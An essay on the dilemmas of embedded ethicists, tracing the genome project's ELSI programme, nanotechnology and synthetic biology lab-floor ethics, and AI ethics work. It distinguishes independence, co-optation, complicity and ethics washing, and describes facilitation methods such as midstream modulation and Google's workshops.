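# The embedded ethicist's dilemma: independence, complicity and co-optation in genomics, laboratory science and AI

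## What an embedded ethicist is and why independence is in question

An embedded ethicist is an ethicist or social scientist who works within a research or development team over time, rather than only reviewing its work from outside. Embedded ethicists have worked in human genetics, nanotechnology, synthetic biology and, more recently, artificial intelligence. They attend the team's meetings, learn its techniques and raise moral questions while the design can still change. The host controls their access to the work and sometimes pays their salary.

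Embedded ethicists face a dilemma. They learn about a technology early and may change a good deal, but they depend on the people whose choices are in question. Outsiders can speak freely but tend to learn about a technology too late to change much. David Collingridge pointed out in 1980 that people can steer a technology most easily in its early stages, when its effects are hardest to foresee, and that the technology is hard to undo by the time its effects are clear. Jongsma and Bredenoord (2020), in *Ethics parallel research*, take this as a reason for ethicists to work alongside developers from early on. They also warn that an ethicist who does so may end up "going native", and that the public may see the ethicist as a window dresser.

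### The genome project's set-aside

The Human Genome Project, the effort to map and sequence human DNA, was the first large experiment in paying for ethics out of a science budget. In October 1988 James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and the new head of the genome office at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), told a reporter that part of the project's money would go to ethics. Most accounts put the share at 3 to 5 per cent. The resulting programme was called ELSI, for the ethical, legal and social implications of the research. Congress had not asked for it. Juengst, who ran the ELSI branch from 1990 to 1994, recalled in *Self-Critical Federal Science?* (1996) that the subcommittee that funded NIH was surprised and sceptical. By 1994 the programme had spent almost $20 million.

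Karabin, Adsit-Morris and colleagues (2024) note in *A conjunctural analysis of the origins of 'embedded ELSI'* that the bioethicist Thomas Murray had already called for such funding at a congressional hearing earlier in 1988, with Watson present. They also note that Congress wrote a 5 per cent share into law in 1993.

Watson gave more than one reason. In a 1992 essay with Juengst, he argued that good science changes the society around it and that scientists should plan for those changes from the start. Juengst reads this at its best as scientific responsibility and at its crassest as enlightened self-interest, because misuse of genetic information could turn society against the research. Karabin and colleagues quote two blunter remarks. In one, Watson said he wanted to "preempt the critics". In the other, which the lawyer Lori Andrews reported from a policy meeting, he said he wanted a group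 that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". Yet people who had worked with him told Hanna (1995), a science policy consultant, that he sincerely thought the issues too important to leave to scientists alone. He also pressed for Jonathan Beckwith, a molecular biologist who was sceptical of the project, to join the programme's working group. Watson may well have meant all of it, but his motives matter less to the question of independence than what the programme allowed people to ask and who could stop them.

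Critics complained that the programme took the value of the science for granted, and Juengst concedes this. ELSI addressed how a genome scientist should conduct "otherwise valuable" work responsibly, which ruled out any ELSI-funded debate on whether the public money would do more good elsewhere. George Annas and Sherman Elias, two early grantees, made the same point in print. In their list of research priorities, they gave no rating to the question of whether the project should go ahead at all, because they thought the project was "not the appropriate funder" for an independent answer.

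The word "implications" narrowed the scope further, because it refers to what follows the science, such as testing, insurance and privacy issues. Carvalho (2012), in *The Human Genome Project and ELSI*, later argued that the programme had reduced ethics to "narrowly defined downstream problems" and had thereby helped to legitimise the project.

ELSI's funding was also a concern. The Council for Responsible Genetics, a public interest group that grew out of the 1970s dispute over recombinant DNA, shared ELSI's interests but announced that it would not seek NIH funds, in order to keep its views independent. Other opponents of the project suspected an attempt to buy off the people most likely to make trouble. Watson was also criticised from the other side. One senior NIH official asked him why he wanted to subsidise "vacuous pronunciamentos". By then Murray had joined the working group. In a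 statement that Hanna reprints, he warned that ELSI did not guarantee that all was well, and that the public might "let down its guard" if it believed otherwise.

Juengst answers the complaint about money in several ways. He says that scholars without a grant have biases of their own, such as disappointment or pride. That is true, but a sponsor, unlike a disappointed applicant, can set other people's agendas. He also points to researchers who studied the project itself, such as the sociologist Stephen Hilgartner, who began with its effect on small laboratories and went on to study how it set priorities, including ELSI's. One geneticist remarked after a review meeting that the programme "feeds the dogs that bite it". Juengst's best argument is that ELSI grantees worked outside NIH and proposed their own topics, and that peer reviewers judged the proposals. This put grantees about as far from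 government influence as publicly funded researchers can be.

The programme's working group, which advised on policy, had no such distance. The genome centre's director could dismiss its members at will, as Hanna points out. After Francis Collins became director in 1993, the group wanted to issue a statement against *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book that claimed racial differences in IQ, and to support an anthology on behavioural genetics. According to Karabin and colleagues, Collins and his staff delayed the statement and vetoed the anthology, arguing that the project had nothing to do with race or behaviour. Andrews, by then the group's chair, resigned in February 1996. Much of this account comes from books by Andrews and Beckwith, who were parties to the quarrel, but an evaluation committee that Collins himself commissioned supported the concern about autonomy. The committee's report, which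 NHGRI (the genome centre's later name) has published, proposed a separate chartered committee on genetics policy in the office of the US health secretary.

So the ELSI grantees' main protection was distance from the project's managers. Embedding gives up much of that distance on purpose.

### From grants to the laboratory floor

Nanotechnology was the next field to take up the idea. At a House science committee hearing in April 2003, the inventor Ray Kurzweil urged setting aside a share of funding for ethics, as the genome project had done, according to the record of the U.S. House of Representatives. In testimony printed in the newsletter NetFuture (2003), the political theorist of technology Langdon Winner instead called for rigorous inquiry by people with "no financial or institutional stake" that might skew their questions or limit their answers. Legislators that year required the US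 nanotechnology programme to integrate research on societal and ethical concerns with the technical work, as Karabin and colleagues report. This integration is in tension with Winner's standard, because anyone who depends on a laboratory for access has some institutional stake in it.

Synthetic biology followed, with the anthropologist Paul Rabinow leading a "human practices" group inside SynBERC, a research centre that the US National Science Foundation began to fund in 2006. Lab-floor ethics is the general name for ethical work done in the laboratory, with the scientists, while the research is under way.

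Organoid biobanks, which Jongsma and Bredenoord discuss, show the appeal of embedding an ethicist. Organoids are small tissues that researchers grow from patients' cells and can store indefinitely. Ordinary informed consent fits them badly because a donor cannot foresee every later use. One alternative is to tell donors at the outset how the biobank will govern the material, and hold the biobank to continuing duties on privacy, donor involvement and the sharing of benefits. An ethicist who understands the science can help write the biobank's rules if they join before those rules are settled, rather than mostly criticizing them years later.

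### Alongside, on request, or on the team

"Working with scientists" covers several arrangements, and the risks to independence differ among them. Karabin and colleagues distinguish three.

The ELSI grants mostly paid for research done alongside a project. Hilgartner, for example, studied the genome project, and no genome scientist had to act on what he found.

In consultation, scientists who think they have a moral problem ask an ethicist for advice, as in the research ethics consultations that Mildred Cho and colleagues described in *Strangers at the Benchside* (2008).

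The most closely embedded ethicists are members of the research team. Jeantine Lunshof spent years as an ethicist at Harvard's Wyss Institute, a bioengineering centre, where the work included joining laboratory meetings, co-writing papers and helping to draft research protocols.

Lunshof is the model that McLennan, Fiske and colleagues (2022), in *Embedded ethics*, hold up for medical AI, in a paper that develops a proposal McLennan and others had made in 2020. They call a dedicated ethicist on the team "arguably" the gold standard. Where money is short, they accept an ethicist from elsewhere who regularly joins development meetings. They reject consultation on request as insufficient, since it leaves the developers to notice the problem in the first place. (The label causes confusion. Harvard's Embedded EthiCS, which brings philosophers into computer science courses, is a teaching programme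 and a different thing.)

Under the proposal, ethicists should take part from planning through implementation, state which ethical theory they rely on, and justify its use for the project. The team should settle at the start who makes decisions and how it will handle disagreements. Final responsibility may stay with the lead developer, as it does with the physician in hospital ethics consultation, or the team may share it more widely. McLennan and colleagues explicitly give up any attempt to govern the technology because they think open conversation with developers requires this.

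The paper cites Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as a warning, since embedded ethicists will often work amid large differences of power. It calls for keeping ethics separate from efforts to make products acceptable or marketable, and anticipates that outside enforcement will sometimes be necessary. It leaves open who would pay the ethicists, but suggests public money for academic pilots and expresses the hope that companies will pay once they see the value to "the bottom line".

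That hope is hard to reconcile with the wish to keep ethics and marketing apart. In *Collaborative, Customized, and Integrated AI Ethics* (2025), Daniel Tigard, a co-author of the proposal, presents embedded ethics as a competitive advantage that yields products people are more likely to adopt, and describes telling developers, "We're not here to police you". This approach may help ethicists gain access to companies, but it also leads companies to expect that they are paying for more marketable products, which an ethicist does not provide by concluding that a product should not exist.

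A host can also limit embedded researchers without silencing them. Karabin and colleagues trace the first embedded ELSI study to a $30 million trial of screening for hereditary hemochromatosis, a disorder in which the body stores too much iron. The trial ran from 2000 to 2006, but NIH had already fixed the ELSI questions, the survey method and the timing of the surveys in its 1998 call for proposals. The questions covered people's experience of screening and left out those who might have declined it. The ELSI researchers were in no position to ask whether the trial should go ahead. Despite this narrow brief, their findings contributed to recommendations against screening the general population, partly because of worries about cost and insurance.

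### Independence, co-optation, complicity and ethics washing

These four words name different failings, though people who argue about embedded ethicists often use them as if they named one. A few invented cases show how much these failings can differ.

Independence is the freedom to reach, state and publish a judgement without losing income, access or standing. It has at least three parts. Financial independence means that the people under scrutiny cannot cut off the ethicist's income. Independence of judgement means that fear, loyalty and assumptions adopted from others do not shape the ethicist's conclusions. Independence of speech means that the ethicist can share those conclusions with others, including the public.

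An ethicist whose income depends on a company can still judge and speak independently. Suppose a robotics firm pays all of Mara's salary. She studies its care robot, decides that it should not go to patients with dementia, and tells the board and a newspaper, although she may lose her job for it.

Tomas spends three years in a synthetic biology laboratory, paid by a university and taking no money from his hosts. He makes close friends there and stops asking who might misuse the organism they are building, at first because the question upsets people he likes, and later because it no longer occurs to him. He would have nothing to declare on a form about financial conflicts of interest, yet he has lost his independence of judgement.

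Priya judges as freely as Mara does, but she has signed an agreement that lets the company block publication. McLennan and colleagues expect embedded ethicists to respect confidentiality and intellectual property like everyone else on the team, so positions like Priya's will be common.

An organisation co-opts a critic when it absorbs them in a way that weakens their criticism and leaves its own aims unchanged. Tomas has been co-opted if the laboratory carries on as before. Lena, by contrast, objects at every meeting to the early sale of a genetic test, and the team writes down her objections and carries on. She is powerless, but she has not been co-opted, because her criticism is as sharp as it was on her first day. Critics who call embedded scholars a "social lubricant" between a technology and the public are accusing them of co-optation, and neither a salary nor a lack of influence is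 enough to prove that charge.

Ethics washing is the use of ethical language, staff or committees to improve a reputation without changing conduct. Lena's employer is ethics washing if it prints her photograph in its annual report as evidence of its high standards, and Lena may not know about it.

Complicity is moral responsibility for contributing, knowingly or negligently, to a wrong that someone else commits. Unlike co-optation, it requires a wrong. If Tomas's laboratory never harms or wrongs anyone, he is not complicit, though he has been a poor critic. Independent people can also be complicit. An outside reviewer with a secure post and no ties to the company shares the blame for harm to patients if they approve a dangerous trial without reading the protocol.

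## How embedding can turn critics into helpers, and when they become complicit

People accept a technology when they go along with it, whether by buying it, using it or simply not protesting, but the technology is acceptable when they have good reason to do so. A market researcher can find out what would make people accept a technology, while an ethicist is supposed to ask whether they should and may conclude that they shouldn't.

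A design change can make people more willing to accept a care robot without giving them a better reason to want it. Bak, Hartman and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care*, describe a laboratory whose robots some nurses found so annoying that they put them in a closet. The developers discovered that health workers accepted the robots more readily when the design repeated gender stereotypes. The workers expected a robot that seemed female, for example, to speak more modestly than one that seemed male.

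Patenaude, Legault and colleagues (2014) argue in *Framework for the Analysis of Nanotechnologies' Impacts and Ethical Acceptability* that regulators often settle for consumers' acceptance of a product. They intervene only when it threatens serious harm to health, safety or the environment, and otherwise let consumers decide what it is worth. Social scientists have also treated acceptance as enough. Early research on how people perceive risk helped companies win the public over to new products, and Patenaude and colleagues quote a French research minister who called understanding how society takes up technologies "an essential factor in competitiveness".

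An ethicist who ends up doing this kind of work is in effect an acceptance engineer. The argument that embedding pushes ethicists in this direction has four premises:

1. Hosts invite ethicists on the assumption that the technology will go ahead.
2. The host decides which contributions count as useful.
3. Ethicists need the host's goodwill to keep their access, so refusal is costly.
4. An ethicist's presence lends the project moral credit, whatever the ethicist advises.

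If all four hold, embedded ethicists will tend to make a technology more accepted without making it more acceptable, even if nobody intends this.

### The technology is already on its way

A 2005 brochure from the International Association of Nanotechnology carried the slogan "It's a nano world, let's make it a better place". In *Design Choices in the Nanoworld*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann thinks the slogan captures how philosophers, social scientists and the public are invited to discuss nanotechnology. They may help decorate and improve the nano world, but not ask whether to enter it.

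In a chapter of *Governing Future Technologies* (2010), edited by Kaiser, Kurath and colleagues, Nordmann and Astrid Schwarz explain why people find such an invitation hard to refuse. Their main example is a 2006 report by Quebec's commission on the ethics of science and technology. The commissioners complained of a "flagrant lack of information" about what nanotechnologies are, admitted that it was easy to get caught up in the general enthusiasm, and then recommended responsible development.

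Nordmann and Schwarz argue that people can say yes to nanotechnology if they see some promise in some version of it, but to say no they have to deny that anyone could develop it responsibly. Nuclear power was easier to oppose because people knew what it was. An opponent of nanotechnology must first define it, and its supporters can then reply that they had something else in mind.

Advice that would in effect halt a technology can be taken as permission to continue. The Quebec commissioners wanted agencies to have ways of assessing the toxicity of nanotechnology products before anyone sold them. Nordmann and Schwarz think this amounted to a moratorium, given the obstacles to developing such methods, yet everyone involved took it as advice to proceed with caution.

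This argument is theoretical, rests on a few documents, and depends largely on how vague "nanotechnology" was. An embedded ethicist usually deals with something more definite, such as Patenaude and colleagues' test case, a shoe sole with a pressure sensor for people with diabetes. An ethicist can reject the shoe sole without rejecting nanotechnology. Nordmann himself wants people to justify nanotechnologies one at a time, and someone in the laboratory is well placed to ask for this. The sponsor's assumptions also don't always determine the outcome, as the hemochromatosis trial showed.

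Judging projects one at a time can leave the larger choices unexamined, however. In *Trennungsarbeit* (2008), Nordmann complains that scholars too easily believe technology is in good hands once scientists listen to them. They behave as if laboratory researchers were the weakest link and decided where technology goes. If that were true, science policy would need only careful researchers and a well-prepared public. Ethics would leave out political questions, such as who sets research priorities and who owns the results, because nobody in the laboratory can answer them.

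The ethicists of 4D PICTURE, a European project developing decision tools for people with breast cancer, prostate cancer or melanoma, see this danger in their own work. Bak and colleagues list 13 ethical challenges for the project, from biased data to the treatment of patients' knowledge, but do not include whether to build the tools at all. They acknowledge that an ethicist so close to research practice may leave "more fundamental ethical questions" undiscussed, such as the growing influence of big technology companies on health care.

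They still want ethicists embedded, because several organisations have already published principles for medical AI and the hard part is applying them. This division of labour is reasonable if somebody else takes up the question of the companies, but the project's ethicists cannot ensure that anyone does.

### What the host finds useful

Scholars who have been embedded are the best source on what their hosts want. In *Taking Roles in Interdisciplinary Collaborations* (2015), Andrew Balmer, Jane Calvert and colleagues drew on more than 45 researcher-years of combined experience as social scientists in British synthetic biology. They found themselves in roles they had not chosen, including the "social lubricant" and the "trophy wife". A "trophy wife" is valuable to the project because she or he is seen with it.

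They also described how hosts recast criticism as a service. Suppose an ethicist tells a team that the public has good reason to distrust its product. The team thanks her warmly and asks for help with its publicity, without recognizing that she was criticizing the product itself.

Balmer and colleagues described their own treatment in one field and one country, so their account cannot show how common these roles are. It also counts against the co-optation argument in one respect, because they noticed what was happening to them and published it, which a thoroughly co-opted critic would not do.

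Ethicists outside the laboratory face similar pressure. *Reflections on different governance styles in regulating science* (Landeweerd, Townend and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with ten experts on the governance of science. One said that policy makers often use expert advice to "get things through". Another, who had served on an advisory commission, summed up the message to academics as "tell us to do the thing we want to do". He said recommendations had to fit a set of possibilities that others had drawn up beforehand. The problem therefore exists without embedding, though embedding may make it worse, since a committee member can usually return to a job elsewhere after the meeting.

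The host does not always decide what is useful. Bak and colleagues, the ethicists in 4D PICTURE, chose literature to suit the consortium's needs and checked their list of issues with its researchers. But they also enlarged the project's agenda by raising the environmental impact of health care and its data, which the original plan had left out, and they asked each part of the project to report how it would address this. The example is modest, because a consortium can discuss its environmental impact without questioning whether it should exist.

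### The cost of saying no

In his 2003 testimony on nanotechnology to the House science committee, Langdon Winner warned that bioethics was a poor model to copy. He said bioethicists had a great deal to say about many fascinating things but rarely said no. He thought scholars of new technology tended to drift towards comfortable questions and become too cosy with the scientists.

A small number of refusals proves little by itself, because most research may deserve approval, and an ethicist who joins early may get a bad plan changed before anyone needs to reject it. Supporting Winner's charge would require evidence that ethicists hold back objections they would otherwise make.

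In interviews by Landeweerd and colleagues, an expert who had served on an advisory commission said that a member who presses a serious objection after the group has spent two hours working towards a consensus may well keep the seat, but will certainly not get "an award at the end of your career". Another interviewee, a philosopher and bioethicist, said that ethicists with their own share of a research project become "institutionally bound" to their partners, and that one might want ethical analysis to be more remote. These are the impressions of two people, but they describe pressures on independence that would not appear in a contract.

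Rewards may do more than penalties to soften criticism. Nordmann writes that the "science wars", the quarrels of the 1990s between scientists and the scholars who study them, have given way to a "love fest". Scholars who crave the respect of scientists now receive plenty of it, and find themselves in what he calls a potentially deadly embrace. He includes himself among them. When he had to formulate a European vision for converging technologies, he wrote a text he describes as suitably propagandistic, and then found that he could also treat it as a contribution to scholarship. In Pod Academy's podcast *its hard to be critical these days*, the sociologist Hilary Rose raises a similar concern about synthetic biology, that working together in the laboratory may dull people's criticism.

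But goodwill can also make an objection more effective. Developers will find it harder to dismiss a complaint as ignorant when it comes from a colleague who has learned their methods than when it comes from a stranger. Whether the colleague speaks up depends partly on the team. Bak and colleagues ask project leaders to promote "psychological safety", meaning that people can raise doubts and admit mistakes without fear of punishment or humiliation. That would help, but the same leaders could withdraw that safety when the doubts are about the project itself.

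### Credit for having an ethicist on the team

Sponsors of nanotechnology have said openly what they hope to gain from ethics. Patenaude and colleagues quote the website of the US National Nanotechnology Initiative, which stated that the handling of ethical, legal and social issues "will determine public trust and the future of innovation". In their introduction to *Governing Future Technologies*, Kaiser and colleagues quote a research centre that considered the study of these issues "central to nanotechnology's success". They add that policy makers regard ethics programmes as a way to overcome resistance, which may not exist. Sponsors who think this way have a reason to want an ethicist on the team even if they plan to ignore the advice.

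Moral credit can therefore help the host even when the ethicist's criticism has not weakened. For example, Lena's photograph in the annual report reassures customers no matter how sharply she objects.

Inviting the public to discuss the ethics of a technology can widen a dispute as well as calm it. France held a national debate on nanotechnology from October 2009 to February 2010, and some participants objected that environment, health and safety were too narrow a basis for judging it.

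Ethicists can also make their advice harder to use as an endorsement. One expert interviewed by Landeweerd and colleagues wanted advisers to spell out what follows from each of several value judgements and leave the choice among them to politics. If that fails, an ethicist can withdraw some of that endorsement by resigning and then explaining why, as Lori Andrews did with the ELSI working group.

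Although Nordmann worries about the embrace, he thinks it is too easy a criticism to "unmask" talk of democratising technology as the promotion of acceptance. Democratic control is worth pursuing even if some of its sponsors have poor motives, and every critic is entangled in some way. He would have scholars start by admitting their own bias and then work to disentangle themselves from within. Similarly, a host's wish for good publicity does not make an embedded ethicist's work worthless. The four premises are good evidence that embedding carries a constant risk of co-optation, but poor evidence that any particular ethicist has been co-opted. Finding that out requires looking at what happened to the ethicist's objections.

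### From co-opted to complicit

A co-opted ethicist becomes complicit only by contributing to a wrong that the host commits. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), the physician Chiara Lepora and the philosopher Robert Goodin argue that people can be complicit without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose, although sharing it makes them more blameworthy. Their blame also depends on how bad the wrong is, how freely and knowingly they acted, and how much their contribution mattered.

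An ethicist can contribute to harm by improving a harmful product, by keeping quiet when others rely on her to speak, or by lending her name. Tomas, for example, stopped asking who might misuse the organism his laboratory was building. If the laboratory releases it without proper safeguards and people fall ill, he is complicit through negligence. He did not foresee the harm, but it was his job to ask, and his silence made it easier for everyone else not to.

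Lena's case is different. Suppose the genetic test harms patients. If she doesn't know about the photograph, she is not to blame for the credibility it gives the company. Once she learns that the company is using her name to reassure buyers, she knowingly contributes to that harm if she stays and says nothing.

Lepora and Goodin point out that complicity can still be justified. They discuss the aid agencies in the camps for Rwandan refugees in 1994, where food and medicine also sustained people who had taken part in the genocide. An agency might have been right to stay, but it would still have been accountable for helping them. Philosophers call this the problem of dirty hands, in which people can do the most good only by taking part in something wrong.

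AI ethicists face this dilemma when they consider joining a company whose products they think are harmful. They would be able to use the company's power to change things, but their presence would make it look more responsible. Unpaid critics face it too when they use a social media platform to warn people about that platform, because they bring it visitors and advertising revenue. Critics who stay away are less complicit, but nobody with power may listen to them.

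Before accepting a post, an ethicist can at least imagine telling the managers about a serious harm, and then telling the public. If she expects the managers to do nothing and then fire her for going public, she will be giving the company credibility and getting little power in return.

### "Someone worse would take the job"

Ethicists who join a company they distrust can easily defend the choice by saying that someone worse would take the job if they refused. Bernard Williams discussed a famous version of this argument in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, can get a job in a weapons laboratory. If he turns it down, a more zealous chemist will take it.

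An invented example helps to test the defence. Nadia, an ethicist, has a job offer from a company whose software screens claims for disability benefit. With no ethicist and no outside criticism, the software will wrongly reject 1,000 claims a year. If Nadia joins, she could prevent 200 of these rejections, but her reputation would help the company sell the software to more agencies, causing 80 more wrongful rejections a year. If she criticises the company from outside instead, she could prevent 90.

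If the company would otherwise leave the post empty, Nadia does more good by joining, which leads to 120 fewer wrongful rejections (200 − 80), compared with 90 fewer if she criticises from outside. The table adds three rivals who might take the post if she refuses it.

| Who takes the post | Prevented inside | Added by lending credit | Prevented from outside | Wrongful rejections a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
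| Nadia | 200 | 80 | 0 | 880 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 90 | 910 |
| A much weaker rival | 50 | 80 | 90 | 940 |
| A fairly good rival | 130 | 80 | 90 | 860 |
| A much weaker rival whom few people know | 50 | 20 | 90 | 880 |

The defence works if the rival is much weaker than Nadia. If she refuses and that rival joins instead, wrongful rejections rise from 880 to 940, and the company gets its moral credit anyway. But if a fairly good rival joins and Nadia criticises from outside, the total falls to 860. On these figures, she should join only if a rival who gives the company the same moral credit would prevent fewer than 110 rejections.

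Nadia's reputation matters as well. If the weak rival is little known and brings the company less credit, her two options are equal. The more trusted an ethicist is, the more harm she can do by lending her name, and the less plausibly she can argue that a replacement would do as much.

The sum leaves out a lot. Nadia has to estimate the figures herself, and if she wants the job, her estimates may be biased. After three years inside the company, she may have become like Tomas, who would have given himself a high score. Her influence could also fade while the company goes on using her name, which would reduce the 200 but not the 80.

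The people harmed are also different from the people helped. The 80 extra rejections fall on claimants in places that would not have bought the software without her, and those claimants never agreed to be harmed so that 200 others could be helped. The credit may also do harm beyond this one company if it persuades legislators that the industry can regulate itself.

The table also doesn't show what ethicists could achieve together. If they all refused the post, the company might have to change the software to get an ethicist. But it will never have to do without one if each ethicist accepts because someone else would take the post anyway.

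Williams himself objected that such calculations ignore that it matters to George whether he or another chemist does the work. A getaway driver is still complicit even if another driver was available. Nadia may be right to take the job, but if she knowingly helps to sell the software, she shares responsibility when it wrongly rejects claims.

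## Facilitators and critics: what each role achieves

An embedded ethicist's role partly determines how much embedding blunts her criticism. A facilitator asks the team questions and may suggest alternatives, but leaves the judgement to the team. A critic also judges the team's aims and choices herself, and objects in public if she has to.

Suppose engineers want a care robot to message relatives whenever a patient refuses medicine. A facilitator would ask whether the patient knows about the messages and might suggest letting patients choose who receives them. A critic might tell the engineers that the robot shouldn't send the messages at all. If they went ahead, the critic might warn hospitals planning to buy the robot.

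### Four modes of collaboration

Fisher, O'Rourke and colleagues (2015), in *Mapping the Integrative Field*, sort collaborations between scholars and technical experts along two dimensions. The first is whether an ethicist works with the goals a team already has or introduces new ones. The second is whether she develops the team's own ability to reflect or brings in knowledge and methods from outside. Together these give four modes, each prone to its own kind of failure.

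| Mode | Goals | Abilities | Example | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitate | The team's own | The team's own | The Toolbox Project, whose workshops help researchers from different disciplines compare their assumptions | The team co-opts the ethicist |
| Augment | The team's own | From outside | Value Sensitive Design, a set of methods for building human values into a technology | The team leaves ethics to the specialist |
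| Problematize | New | The team's own | Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR), in which a scholar in the laboratory questions researchers about their decisions | The team resists |
| Reform | New | From outside | Human Practices, Paul Rabinow's programme in synthetic biology | The team ejects the ethicist |

The facilitator model covers three of the four modes. The fourth, reform, is closest to the critic model. Fisher and colleagues expect reform to be the hardest to carry out, because experts have to learn the most and get the least help with their own aims. But all four modes are forms of collaboration, so the grid doesn't cover an ethicist who takes her objection to a newspaper.

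### Watch dog or companion

Two philosophers of technology, Armin Grunwald and Peter-Paul Verbeek, describe the ethicist's role differently in *Ethics on the Laboratory Floor*, a 2013 collection edited by Simone van der Burg and Tsjalling Swierstra. Grunwald compares the ethicist to a "watch dog" who detects situations in which researchers need to think about their responsibilities. The ethicist can then clarify the problem and suggest what to do, but detection matters most because the other steps depend on it. Verbeek thinks ethicists should move from "assessing" technologies to "accompanying" their development and use.

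Verbeek reasons that technology always shapes what people do and experience, so ethics cannot judge it from outside. Ultrasound scans, an example he has used elsewhere, changed how expectant parents see a foetus and which decisions they feel they have to make. An ethicist who assesses ultrasound today uses moral ideas that ultrasound helped to form.

Nobody can stand outside technology altogether, but people can stand outside a particular project. A doctor who has relied on scans for her whole career can still judge that a new scanner raises too many false alarms. She is outside the company that makes it in the ways that matter, since she doesn't depend on its money and hasn't spent years hoping the scanner will succeed.

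An ethicist who accompanies a technology must also assess it. She can't help steer its design without thinking that some versions are better than others, and she may conclude that the best choice is not to build it. Verbeek's premise gives critics good reason to be modest about their own standards, but it doesn't justify giving up judgment.

Grunwald's "watch dog" can also be an embedded ethicist, since he wants ethicists to work closely with researchers and prompt reflection throughout the research. He and Verbeek therefore disagree less about where ethicists should work than about whether they should pass judgement.

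Andrew Balmer, Jane Calvert and colleagues, who had been cast as lubricants and trophy wives, called for a "post-ELSI" approach in which social scientists and scientists define problems together. Their rules of thumb, published in 2016, include experimenting jointly, taking risks and talking openly about goals the two sides don't share. The last of these leaves room for serious disagreement. But if collaboration becomes the standard for good work, scholars who criticise from a distance may look merely unhelpful.

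One reply to the post-ELSI call is that the field should keep several approaches, including criticism. Fisher and colleagues similarly argue that any of their four modes can support responsible innovation, and they don't want the field to settle on one method or one set of norms. Several approaches are useful because they fail in different ways. A facilitator may hear about a problem months before any outsider does, but may also come to share an assumption that an outsider could notice.

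### Eight doctoral students in Delft and Tempe

Midstream modulation is the best documented way of facilitating reflection in a laboratory. Erik Fisher developed it during three years in an engineering laboratory, and it became the method of STIR. "Midstream" refers to the research stage, after funders have chosen what to support and before regulators deal with the results.

Schuurbiers (2011), in *What happens in the Lab*, describes using the method with doctoral students in molecular biology at Delft University of Technology in 2008 and Arizona State University in Tempe in 2009. He worked with four students, two at each university, for 12 weeks each:

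1. He interviewed the students about the aims of their research, who made the decisions, and its social and ethical side.
2. He spent 8 to 12 hours a week in the laboratory, watching the work and attending group meetings.
3. He and each student regularly took a recent decision apart. They identified the opportunity that prompted it, the considerations that counted, the alternatives and the outcome.
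4. He drew a map of how the decisions were connected, which the student corrected and he redrew.
5. He interviewed the students again at the end.

Four other students served as controls and gave only the first and last interviews.

Some of the results would please any supervisor. One student found a calculation error while reviewing his work, both to explain it to Schuurbiers and to prepare a talk. Another saw from the map how many lines of research he had taken on and realised he had to choose among them.

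The clearest change in behaviour concerned safety. Schuurbiers noticed that students wore two gloves to keep a harmful chemical off their skin, but then opened cupboards without taking off the outer one. When he mentioned this at a group meeting, it started a heated argument about safety rules, including the rule on lab coats, which hardly anyone followed. A few days later, several members were wearing their coats. One told him that hers had been lying clean and ironed on her chair, and that she had put it on when she saw a colleague wearing his, because then there would be two of them.

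Schuurbiers calls this first-order learning, in which people get better at pursuing aims they already have. He was more interested in second-order learning, in which they question the aims and assumptions behind their work.

One Delft student, for example, had chosen to put a mouse gene into a micro-organism, although a human gene would also have worked. He had discussed the choice with his supervisors in purely technical terms, but he told Schuurbiers that he was uneasy about putting "a piece of human" into a microbe. Schuurbiers brought this moral reason into the open, although the student had already acted on it.

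The students in another conversation believed that research benefits society but struggled to explain how their own projects did. They argued that nobody can predict which research will prove useful, so scientists should be free to follow their curiosity. Yet private organisations paid for most of their projects and expected practical results. Schuurbiers asked one student how a funder should choose between projects if their usefulness is unpredictable. The student answered that politicians should follow what most people want. Schuurbiers then asked whether he would quit if most people rejected genetic modification. He said he would probably look for a different approach, then said he didn't know.

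So a facilitator can get researchers to question the framework of their work. But Schuurbiers doesn't report that anyone changed a research plan as a result, and he sees the value of these conversations in the reflection itself. He also presents his findings as examples and quotations, without comparing how the two groups of students changed, so the controls add little.

He acknowledges the method's limits and warns against generalising from so few people. The students became willing to discuss wider questions because he had first been useful to them, and as a guest he couldn't let criticism spoil good relationships. If he and his hosts had disagreed strongly about values, he would have had no "jurisdiction". In his doctoral thesis, *Social Responsibility in Research Practice* (2010), he argues that nobody can force researchers to reflect, because they have a lot of autonomy and many believe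 ethics is none of their business. This is a good reason to begin as a facilitator, but it doesn't help when researchers have reflected and still want to do something dangerous.

Midstream modulation can also change what researchers plan to do. In *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, one participant at first treated public engagement as a burden but was planning specific activities by the twelfth week. Few hosts would object to a scientist who wants to talk to the public, so a harder test would be whether the method can produce a change that the host doesn't want.

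In *Lab Work Goes Social, and Vice Versa* (2011), the sociologist of science Brian Wynne welcomed Schuurbiers's results but pointed out that funders and investors shape research before it reaches the laboratory. His example of how to influence them was the British dispute over genetically modified crops, in which protesters destroyed field trials. In 2004 an expert panel convened by the country's main public funder of crop research recommended taking public concerns into account and giving more priority to crops without transferred genes. By 2007 the funder had begun to redirect its money.

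Wynne gives part of the credit to the protesters, and part to the scientists who responded intelligently and the social scientists, himself among them, who had explained what people objected to. This is a single case, and he was involved in it. Still, the protesters helped to change what laboratories study without being invited to take part.

### Google's workshops

Most of this work has taken place in universities. Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer (2012) noted that few people had tried midstream modulation in industry, where companies may be reluctant to have a scholar in the laboratory for months. Google has used a shorter form of facilitation, which Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2026) describe in *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration*. Its facilitators ran more than 70 "moral imagination" workshops for about 1,000 participants between 2019 and 2025.

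A workshop lasts one or two days. The facilitators first write a story about a future in which the team's product raises moral problems, and the engineers play the people affected, such as users, regulators or someone trying to misuse it. The team then discusses which values are at stake and who is responsible for what, and writes commitments that can go into its ordinary planning documents. The facilitators also invite the team to ask whether it is solving the right problem and whether it should drop some of its aims.

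Lange and colleagues identify 24 ways such a workshop can fail. In one session, a facilitator made a mistake about a system's architecture and several engineers withdrew, until a colleague who knew more about the technology admitted the error and explained why the ethical point still applied. In another, a senior manager spoke first and used ethical considerations to justify decisions he had already made. The facilitators asked everyone to write down their answers before speaking, and by the afternoon junior engineers were challenging him.

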